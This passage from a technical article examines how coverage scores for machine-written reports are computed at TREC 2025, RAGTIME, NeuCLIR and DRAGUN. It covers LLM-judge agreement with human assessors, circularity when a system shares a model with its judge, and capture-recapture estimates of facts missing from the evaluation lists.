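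A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.25 to 0.75. If only eight of the units are vital and the report covers four of them, the standard error of its vital recall is 0.18. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because units are rarely independent. A heater report that draws on the recall notice tends to include several facts from it, and one that misses the notice may include none of them. If the 16 units came in four groups of four, and reports always included or omitted whole groups, the standard error would be 0.25.

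This also helps explain why agreement improved when both scores used the edited lists. Two lists for the same topic are like two samples, and a report can happen to cover one better than the other. If people and a model use the same list, the choice of list affects both scores equally, and the scores can differ only in how people and the model match the report to the list.

Averaging over many topics removes most of this noise. RAGTIME's assessors completed 34 topics in 2025. Averaging over that many reduces a standard error of 0.125 per topic to 0.125 / √34, or about 0.02.

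That figure covers only the choice of units. A system's average also depends on which topics the organizers choose, because it does better on some than on others. Lawrie and colleagues found that, for the NeuCLIR track's reports from Chinese news, the leading runs' coverage had standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.22 across topics. One run averaged 0.327 with a standard deviation of 0.219. With about 14 units per list, the choice of units would explain only around 30% of that run's variance across topics. On 34 topics, its average would have a standard error of nearly 0.04, about twice the figure for units alone. Comparing two systems on the same topics is more precise, since a hard topic usually lowers both scores.

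### Score levels at TREC 2025

The 2025 RAG track shows how scores change as models take over more of the work. The table gives strict vital recall on 22 topics, from results Upadhyay and colleagues published. The last column is the average for the 20 hand-scored runs without the two weakest.

| List | Matching | Kun-Third | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | combined | Average of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
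| Edited by assessors | Assessors | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Edited by assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Written by models from documents assessors judged relevant | GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Written by models from documents models judged relevant | GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Automating only the matching raised the score of Kun-Third, the best run under human scoring, from 0.39 to 0.48 but dropped it to second place among these runs. The fully automatic scores in the last row have the average closest to the human average, probably because two errors partly cancel out. GPT-4.1's generous matching raises the scores, while lists based on machine-selected documents happen to lower them. A close average is therefore weak evidence that the lists and the matching are accurate.

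Automatic scoring reproduced the human rankings of runs better than the human score levels. With the edited lists, tau between the rankings from assessors' matching and those from GPT-4.1's matching is about 0.83 for all 20 runs and 0.73 for the ten best. Upadhyay and colleagues found that strict vital scores agreed most closely with the human scores when only the matching was automatic. For sub-narrative coverage, however, run rankings agreed slightly more with the human ones when models also wrote the lists. A single match can decide whether a subtopic counts as covered, which may make this score more sensitive to matching errors.

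The scores show no sign that GPT-4.1 rates its own text more highly. Such a bias could explain why its scores were higher than the assessors', after GPT-4o's were lower in 2024. Automatic matching raised scores by an average of 0.09 both for the three runs with GPT-4.1 in their names and for the other 17, although some of those 17 may also have used the model.

The lists may have contributed, even though people and GPT-4.1 used the same ones. Some of the 2025 units were broad, like the one about business interests in sport, and a lenient judge can easily find something in an answer that resembles a broad statement. The assessors' standards may also have changed. Having GPT-4.1 match the 2024 answers, which already have human labels, would take little work and would separate the model's effect from the other possible causes.

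Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the 2025 scores, because automatic matching raised one run's score by 0.03 and another's by 0.16.

### A larger gap at RAGTIME

The gap was larger in the 2025 RAGTIME track. Lawrie and colleagues had assessors write the lists for both kinds of scoring, and used Llama 3 70B as the automatic judge. The extractive_rag run had a coverage of 0.498 when scored automatically and 0.227 when scored by people. The highest human score for any run was 0.232.

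Because RAGTIME requires a supporting citation for each covered unit, differences in judging citations, as well as in matching, could cause the gap. Llama judged that 77.1% of extractive_rag's sentences had proper support, compared with 55.0% in the human scoring. If the covered units were spread evenly over the sentences, the stricter human citation judgments would lower 0.498 to about 0.355 (0.498 × 0.550 / 0.771). By this rough estimate, citation judgments account for about half the gap, and matching probably accounts for most of the rest.

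Some of the strictness in the human scores came from a model, because GPT-5 Mini had filled in about a third of the citation labels. When Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the scores, treating every label missing from the human data as "not supported" barely changed the coverage ranking (tau 0.998), but treating every one as "supported" changed it noticeably (tau 0.818). GPT-5 Mini had evidently labeled almost all of these citations "not supported", so the true human scores may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

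Tau between the human and automatic coverage rankings was 0.549. In the multilingual task, the run with the highest human coverage score ranked 18th on automatic coverage, and the run with the highest automatic score (0.500) ranked 15th on human coverage. Near-ties do not explain the disagreement, because a version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with similar scores was even lower, at 0.417.

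Automatic scoring mainly separated weak runs from good ones. Several runs covered almost nothing by either method, and any reasonable metric would rank those last. Among the 20 runs with the highest human coverage, tau between the automatic and human rankings is about zero. Their human scores range only from 0.170 to 0.232, so modest differences in judgment could reorder them, and 34 topics are too few for the human scores to rank them reliably. Still, a developer trying to improve one of the better systems would have learned little from its automatic rank.

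The same problem can exist even when tau is high for a whole evaluation. *DoGMaTiQ* describes an analysis by Clarke and Dietz of 75 retrieval systems from TREC 2024. Human and automatic relevance judgments had a tau of 0.89 for all the systems, but only 0.51 for the top 20. Researchers should therefore report agreement among the best systems separately, since most new systems compete with those.

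RAGTIME's longer reports received only automatic scores, because human scoring would have cost too much. The systems' coverage rankings on short and long reports had a tau of 0.583, even though both rankings used automatic scores. Lawrie and colleagues suggest that noise in the automatic scoring may explain the difference. Without human scores for the long reports, nobody can tell whether the systems really performed differently at the two lengths.

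### Tests with other lists and judges

Agreement was much better in DRAGUN, another TREC track from 2025, where systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide whether to trust a news article. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how assessors researched 30 articles on the open web and listed questions and answers that a good report should cover. They wrote these lists before seeing any reports, so the systems' output could not influence them. An open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, then matched the reports to the lists. Its ranking of 26 runs had a tau of 0.872 with the assessors' ranking.

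For every article, the model received two other reports that an assessor had labeled. These examples probably helped it learn how that assessor applied the list. DRAGUN's coverage score also gave half credit for partial matches and did not require citations, which removed two sources of disagreement found elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

Despite this high tau, the model was much less reliable on individual labels. It matched the assessors on 86.7% of them, but always choosing "absent" would have matched 86.4%, and kappa was only 0.50.

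*DoGMaTiQ* tested human-written and machine-written lists with the same automatic matcher. Scores from the machine-written lists agreed with fully human scores only slightly less well than scores from the assessors' lists did.

| Lists used with automatic matching | Tau, NeuCLIR 2024 | Tau, RAGTIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.630 | 0.578 |
| Written by *DoGMaTiQ*'s models | 0.586 | 0.505 |

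Automating the lists therefore reduced agreement with human scores only a little here, but the automatic scores already disagreed considerably with human scores when people wrote the lists. For RAGTIME, *DoGMaTiQ* reports a tau of 0.505 between fully automatic and fully human scores. It also reports a tau of 0.734, but that figure compares its lists with human lists after the same automatic judge has matched both, so any mistakes the judge makes with both lists count as agreement.

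Rerunning an evaluation can also change the result. An earlier study found a tau of 0.73 for human lists with automatic matching on NeuCLIR, but *DoGMaTiQ* got 0.63 for the same experiment. After discussion with the earlier researchers, *DoGMaTiQ* attributed the difference to random variation in the model's output and to stricter versions of the scoring software.

Different judges can disagree too. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which evaluates machine-written research summaries, used three language models as judges to score five systems. Coverage was the metric most sensitive to the choice of judge, and some pairs of judges had no statistically significant correlation. With only five systems, even a fairly strong correlation may not be significant, so this result is a reason to try several judges but doesn't prove that they disagree.

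### When a system and its judge share a model

An automatic judge's scores may match human scores for today's systems but not for a system that uses the same model or method as the judge. Dietz and colleagues call this problem circularity. They demonstrated it with UMBRELA, the LLM-based tool that selected documents for the automatic lists in 2024. For 60 retrieval systems from that year's RAG track, UMBRELA and human assessors produced similar rankings, with a tau of 0.84. When Dietz and colleagues simulated versions of the systems that also used UMBRELA, tau fell to 0.63 overall and was 0.44 for the top 20.

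Using UMBRELA improved the systems' results according to human judgments, so developers have a good reason to adopt such tools, and circularity can arise without anyone trying to mislead. A system that shares a method with the automatic judge can also score far higher than human judgments support.

Fact lists have the same weakness. When Claude wrote *DoGMaTiQ*'s candidate units for RAGTIME, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.734 with the ranking from human lists. When Llama wrote them, tau was only 0.319. *DoGMaTiQ* attributes the drop mainly to ten runs from a system that also used Llama. Circularity is probably not the only cause, because Llama's units were also less tailored to the person requesting the report. On a subset with one run per team, which should limit the influence of those ten runs, Llama's tau rose to 0.485, still well below Claude's 0.748.

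Concern about shared models is older than current LLM judges. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that metrics that score a text without comparing it to a human answer favour the output of their own model and similar ones, and can penalize better text, including text written by people. It recommends using these metrics to understand how a model behaves, not to measure progress. A coverage score based on a machine-written list carries some of the same risk, because a model instead of a person defines what a good answer is. Mayfield and colleagues therefore require that people create the evaluation data, although they allow a machine to do the scoring.

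Favouritism is hard to measure because models also differ in the answers they write. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) controls for this by having different judges check the same answers for errors against source passages. It attributes the remaining differences in how often judges flagged errors to the behaviour of the models that wrote the answers and to labels that did not quite fit the task. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none was false. Some of the answers contained a different error from the one the label recorded. The study concerns false statements, so it does not show whether judges overlook omissions that they would make themselves.

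Even a separate model used as the judge may share blind spots with the system under test, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Dietz and colleagues suggest combining the votes of several models and excluding any judge related to the system under test. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also recommends using several judges, and advises researchers to score every system with the same model, prompt and settings and to publish those details. It warns against using a model to fill gaps in human labels, as RAGTIME's organizers did, because some systems may then face a more lenient judge than others.

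Both papers also call for continued human checks. Scoring a sample of new reports by hand each time the judge or the systems change would show whether automatic scores still agree with human scores. The sample should include plenty of reports from the strongest systems, where automatic rankings have been least reliable, and from any systems that share a model with the judge.

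## Estimating what the list itself leaves out

The heater summary gets no credit for X, the complaint that the firm ignored, because X isn't on the list. A person and a model who match the summary to that list will both give it 3/8. If X belongs on the list, both scores are wrong, and because they agree, comparing them won't reveal the error.

Adding X to the list raises the summary's coverage to 4/9, or 0.44. It also lowers the score of every summary that lacks X. A summary that contains only A, C and G would fall from 3/8 to 3/9, or 0.33, so two summaries that had the same score would now differ by 0.11.

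### How facts go missing from a list

Sometimes the person who makes the list never sees the document containing the fact. The document may be missing from the collection. Lawrie and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a fault in language identification had excluded about 765,000 Chinese news stories when they built the NeuCLIR collection. More often, the document is there but no pooled system ranks it high enough for an assessor to read. RAGTIME's pools took only the top three documents from each search run, and its organizers weren't trying to judge every relevant document.

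Assessors can also read a document that contains an answer and judge it not relevant. In the NeuCLIR report task, 541 Chinese documents contained an answer to a listed question, but 372 of them (69%) counted as not relevant in the judgments made for the search task. The figures were 55% for Persian and 60% for Russian. One reason is that the second-lowest of the four relevance grades counted as not relevant. A list made only from documents judged relevant would miss any fact that appears only in the others. NeuCLIR's assessors reduced this risk by also reading every document that a report cited.

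Limiting a list's length also removes facts. Xu, Long and colleagues (2025) object in *RAVine* that many queries have more units than such limits allow, and that a model updating one running list can overwrite important units. They made new lists for the queries of the 2024 RAG track. A model extracted units from each relevant document separately, a program grouped similar units, and the model merged each group. Units that resembled no others stayed on the list, so a fact found in only one document could survive. They shortened only the longest lists. Some of the units that a stricter limit would have removed are probably trivial, so a longer list may not contain more of the essential facts.

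The person making the list may also see a fact and decide that it doesn't belong. RAGTIME deliberately bases the required content for each report request on a single opinion. That makes the list consistent, but another assessor might have included a fact that this one left out.

Finally, the evidence can change. If the maker extends the recall to a second model next month, the heater list will be out of date. Even systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question, quickly become outdated, as Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) note in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by having systems search a fixed set of web pages, so the list stays consistent with those pages. But they can't use that list to judge a system that searches the live web and reports newer facts.

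### Missing facts in the NeuCLIR reports

The 2024 NeuCLIR track offers direct evidence of how much its lists left out. Assessors checked whether each sentence of a report answered a question on the list. If it did, they selected the matching answer or marked "other answer" if the answer was new. If it did not, they chose one of four labels: a crucial fact that should have been on the list, a fact that was on topic but unnecessary, an irrelevant fact, or no new fact. They made these choices without seeing whether the sentence had citations.

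The table shows Lawrie and colleagues' averages. The counts of unlisted facts include only sentences that the cited documents support, which should exclude most made-up claims.

| Language of the documents | Questions on the list, per request | Unlisted crucial facts, per report | Unlisted topical facts, per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 13.7 | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| Persian | 13.8 | 1.89 | 3.83 |
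| Russian | 13.8 | 0.55 | 3.90 |

The one or two crucial facts are an average per report, and each language had 17 runs. An average Chinese list lacked only one or two crucial facts if every report on a request contained the same unlisted ones, but about 27, roughly twice its 14 questions, if each report contained different ones. The averages don't show how much the reports overlapped, so the true number could be anywhere in this range.

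A report's coverage score depends on which missing facts are added to the list. Suppose a report covers 33% of a Chinese list and also contains 1.57 crucial facts that the list lacks. Adding only those facts to the list would raise the report's coverage to about 40%. Adding all 27 missing facts would lower it to about 15%.

The distinction between crucial and topical facts is also uncertain. Reports from Russian news had the fewest unlisted crucial facts but the most unlisted topical facts. Assessors working in different languages may have applied the distinction differently.

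Following ARGUE, NeuCLIR's scoring did not penalize a supported sentence for containing an unlisted fact. But even if that fact was crucial, the sentence earned no coverage credit and left less of the report's 2,000-character limit for listed facts.

These counts cannot include facts missing from both the list and all the reports. Estimating how many such facts exist requires a different method.

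### Comparing two independent lists

An evaluator can have a second person make a list for the same request without seeing the first one. Suppose the first list has 16 units, the second has 15, and 12 units are on both. The first list therefore contains 12 of the second list's 15 units, or 80%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the facts that belong, the first list should also contain about 80% of the total:

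total = units on first list × units on second list / units on both = 16 × 15 / 12 = 20

The two lists together have 19 different units, so about one fact is missing from both.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

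They also show that the usual formulas can be misleading when the numbers are small. If every unit on the second list is also on the first, the formula above suggests that nothing is missing, although both people could have overlooked the same fact. For lists whose lengths the evaluator fixes in advance, Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate:

facts missing from both = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c − 2)

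Here a is the number of units only on the first list, b the number only on the second, and c the number on both, which must be more than 2. In the example, the estimated number of units missing from both lists is (4 + 1)(3 + 1) / (12 − 2) = 2, so the estimated total is 21 and the first list contains 76% of it.

The standard deviation of this estimate is about 2.2, which is larger than the estimate. Under the same model, there is about a 96% chance that no more than six facts are missing from both lists. If zero to six are missing, the first list holds between 64% and 84% of the total. Comparing two lists of this length can show that a list is seriously incomplete, but it can't measure the gap precisely.

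The method also assumes that both people work from the same request and evidence, that every unit they list really belongs, and that the evaluator recognizes when two units state the same fact. If the evaluator failed to match two of the 12 shared units because their wording differed, the basic formula would give 16 × 15 / 10 = 24 instead of 20.

The least realistic assumption is that every fact is equally likely to be listed. Anyone who reads the heater documents will notice the product recall, but few may notice the ignored complaint in a regulator's letter. Suppose there are really 31 facts, and both people list all 11 prominent ones but only a few of the 20 obscure ones.

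| | Facts that belong | First list | Second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Obscure | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 16 | 15 | 12 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the basic formula again gives a total of 20. This implies that the first list holds 80% of the facts, when it actually holds 52%. The prominent facts make the lists overlap heavily, so both look more complete than they are. It is therefore safer to treat the estimated number of missing facts as a minimum.

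Two language models would probably have the same problem, since they may notice and overlook similar things. Two people who read the same pool of documents also cannot find facts that appear only outside it, so the second person should ideally search independently. However, if the evaluator asks the second person to look for unusual facts, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

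With more than two lists, an evaluator can use Anne Chao's formula, which allows some items to be harder to find than others. It estimates the number of missing items as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of items on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two. Many items found once and few found twice suggest that many more are missing.

In the earlier pyramid example, four writers summarized the heater documents. Two facts (G and H) appeared in only one summary each, and two others (E and F) appeared in exactly two, so the formula gives 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 missing fact. That happens to match the absence of X, but the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 8 to 19. The writers also had a length limit and may have left facts out on purpose, but the formula counts such omissions as failures to find the facts.

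### Results from literature searches

Medical researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many studies their searches missed. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) searched about eleven years of one diabetes journal for randomized trials, once through the Medline database and once, independently, by hand. *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, by Airey, Spoor and colleagues, reports that both searches found the same 115 trials, Medline alone found another 35, and the hand search alone found another 8.

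The basic formula gives 150 × 123 / 115, or about 160 trials, of which the two searches together found 158. The 95% confidence interval was 158 to 164. The hand search found only about 77% of the estimated total, and Spoor and colleagues attribute its misses to human error. A careful person working alone can evidently miss a lot, even when recognizing trials, which is easier than deciding whether a fact is important.

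The estimated share of missing items can be quite different for loosely relevant and strictly relevant material. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009, *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching*) applied the method to four databases for a review on managing osteoporosis. Judging by titles and abstracts, they had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles. Judging by full texts, they had found 42 of an estimated 49. Similarly, a list of facts may include nearly all the vital units but lack many of the useful ones, so an evaluator should estimate completeness separately for each.

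Neither study could check its estimate against the true number. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) could, in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, because they used collections in which people had already labelled every document. In one example, five programs searched 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. After 500 documents, they had found 92 relevant ones, 40 found by only one program and 33 by exactly two. Chao's formula gave 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24 missing documents, for a total of 116 (95% confidence interval 103 to 145). Another version of the method, which also used the documents found by three or more programs, gave a total of 125.

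Both estimates were close to 120, but this was a favourable case because the programs searched independently, the numbers were fairly large, and it was clear what counted as one document. Different statistical models can disagree much more. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers estimated the number of missing articles in two ways. The estimates were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

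Even an accurate estimate of how many items are missing does not show how much they matter. Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main results of 2,512 systematic reviews using only the 89% of studies indexed in PubMed, a free medical database. Most results barely changed, but in about one review in ten, the result changed by at least 20% or no usable data remained. A fact list that is 89% complete could likewise lack the one fact that would change a reader's decision.

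### Reporting a range

An evaluator who suspects that facts are missing can report a range for coverage. If a report covers 12 of the first list's 16 units, it scores 0.75. Suppose four more facts belong on the list. If the report contains none of them, its true coverage is 12/20, or 0.60. If it contains all four, its true coverage is 16/20, or 0.80. In general, for a list of L units of which a report covers c, with m units missing from the list:

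lowest coverage = c / (L + m)

highest coverage = (c + m) / (L + m)

In the capture-recapture example, the second list contains three of the four missing facts, so the evaluator can check the report for them. If the report contains one of the three, its coverage is between 13/20 and 14/20, or 0.65 and 0.70. This range assumes that only one fact is missing from both lists. If six are missing from both, the range is 13/25 to 19/25, or 0.52 to 0.76. The evaluator should therefore publish the assumed number of missing facts along with the range.

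Lawrie and colleagues used the same approach for RAGTIME's missing citation labels. Applying it to missing facts is harder because the evaluator also has to estimate how many there are.

Ranges can also show whether a comparison between systems is safe. Suppose one report covers 12 of the 16 listed units and another covers 10. If the list is missing four facts, their recall ranges are 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.70. These overlap, but the second report is better only if it contains at least three more of the missing facts than the first. That would be surprising if the reports came from similar systems, but more plausible if the second system searched sources that the list's maker never saw.

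### Adding new facts and rescoring

Reports themselves can help to repair a list. NeuCLIR's assessors had already done the first part of this work by labelling crucial facts that the list lacked, although the scores did not use them. The full procedure would be:

1. Collect the supported statements in all the reports that match nothing on the list.
2. Remove the systems' names, merge statements of the same fact, and have an assessor decide which facts belong, given the request.
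3. Add those facts to the list and match every report to them, including reports scored in earlier years.
4. Publish the new scores with a version number for the list.

When a new fact is added to the list, the evaluator has to rescore every system because the denominator changes for all of them. Giving the heater summary credit for X while scoring other summaries on the old list would be unfair. Rescoring takes little work because the old matching decisions still stand. For a request with 45 reports, adding three facts would require 135 new decisions.

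Samuel and colleagues describe an earlier choice between fixed and growing lists of subtopics. In TREC's web track from 2009 to 2011, organizers set each query's subtopics in advance and never added to them. In tasks at NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation series similar to TREC, participants proposed subtopics, and assessors grouped the proposals and voted on how likely each one was to be what a user wanted. This let participants contribute ideas the organizers hadn't thought of.

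However, a list that grows this way can favour the systems that contribute to it. A team that submits ten versions of its system has more chances to get its facts onto the list than a team that submits one. Hiding the systems' names and merging duplicates help, but an assessor may still be inclined to accept a fact as important because the sentence containing it is well written. The assessor should also be willing to reject true facts, or the list will grow until no report of reasonable length can cover it.

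New facts from reports also cannot reveal what every report left out, so this method works best together with an independent list.

### Whether old lists are fair to new systems

Researchers often reuse a list to score systems that did not exist when assessors made it. A new system may find facts that the older ones missed and get no credit for them. To test for a similar bias in judged documents, researchers remove the documents that only one team contributed to the pool, rescore all the systems and see whether the ranking changes.

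Lawrie and colleagues did this for a NeuCLIR task in which systems searched Chinese scientific abstracts. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after was 0.97 on a measure that emphasizes the top 20 results and 0.92 on recall within the top 1,000 documents. They concluded that the collection was reusable.

This is good evidence for reusing the document judgments but weaker evidence for reusing fact lists. A new system can find a fact that isn't on the list even if assessors have judged every document it retrieves. Only four teams, including the organizers, contributed to the pools, and their systems all dated from the same year. A system built several years later may differ from all of them much more than they differed from each other. The lower tau for recall also matters, because coverage is a form of recall.

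A similar test for fact lists would remove the units that came only from documents one team had found, then rescore all the reports. If that team's rank fell sharply, the list would probably be unfair to new systems too. NeuCLIR's data should make this possible because the assessors linked each answer to the documents that contain it.

Other collections lack such links. To reuse the 2024 RAG track's lists in CoverageBench, Samuel and colleagues had a Llama model check each relevant document for each unit. Counting a document as relevant if the model found at least one unit in it gave 69% precision and 90% recall against the original relevance judgments. This matching makes the old lists usable for new search systems, but it cannot add facts missing from the lists.

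Reuse can also give new systems an unfair advantage. Once a list is public, developers can tune a system to it, deliberately or not. Even an unpublished list may be predictable if a language model wrote it. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) argues that a capable system can reproduce or approximate such a list. It therefore uses the 2024 NeuCLIR lists, which assessors made without a model's help, to test the effect of predicting a list. A system's guesses don't have to be exact to earn credit. In one example, a sentence written to answer how many lawsuits Bayer had lost over its weedkiller Roundup could also answer a listed question about what the lawsuits alleged.

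Scores based on an old list can thus be too low for a system that finds new facts and too high for one that predicts the old ones. Before relying on such a list, an evaluator could have someone read a sample of reports from old and new systems and count the crucial facts that the list lacks. If the new system's reports average, say, three such facts and the old system's average only one, the list needs updating before anyone compares the systems' scores.

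### Whether a complete list can exist

All these methods assume that some set of facts belongs on the list, whether or not anyone has found them. One objection is that no such set exists, because a fact belongs on a list only if some reader needs it. RAGTIME's organizers accepted that the list depends on the reader when they gave the same problem statement to requesters with different backgrounds.

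When a unit is only on the first of two lists, the second person may have overlooked it or may have seen and rejected it. Capture-recapture treats both cases as oversights. Webster and Kemp's formulas assume that the searchers have agreed that every item they count is relevant.

An evaluator can meet this condition by showing each person the other's unmatched units after both lists are finished. Suppose the second person rejects two of the first list's four extra units, and the first person rejects one of the second list's three. Each list now has 14 agreed units, 12 of them shared, and the basic formula gives 14 × 14 / 12, or about 16 facts instead of 20. Much of the apparent gap came from disagreement about what the reader needed. The evaluator should report the rejected units separately, since they show how much the list depends on who made it.

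Facts are also hard to count because people can divide them differently. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes a way to estimate how many items a language model could produce beyond those it already has. The method works for named theorems and diseases, which are easy to count. It would be hard to apply to proof techniques, because a proof can combine several of them in complicated ways. The content of a report is somewhere in between. "Twelve fires" is easy to count as one fact, but one person might count an explanation of the faulty thermostat as one fact and another might count it as five. They need to agree on how finely to divide the facts before anyone compares their lists.

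The objection rules out a single complete list for all readers, but completeness is still meaningful for a particular reader and purpose. NeuCLIR's assessors worked from a specific request and still found supported facts missing from the list that they considered crucial, so those gaps were more than differences in readers' tastes.

When readers' needs differ, an evaluator can make a separate list for each kind of reader. A list for heater owners might contain A to F, and the summary would cover two of the six facts, or 0.33. A journalist's list might contain A, B, C and X, and the same summary would cover three of the four, or 0.75. The evaluator can then look for facts missing from each list with that list's reader in mind.
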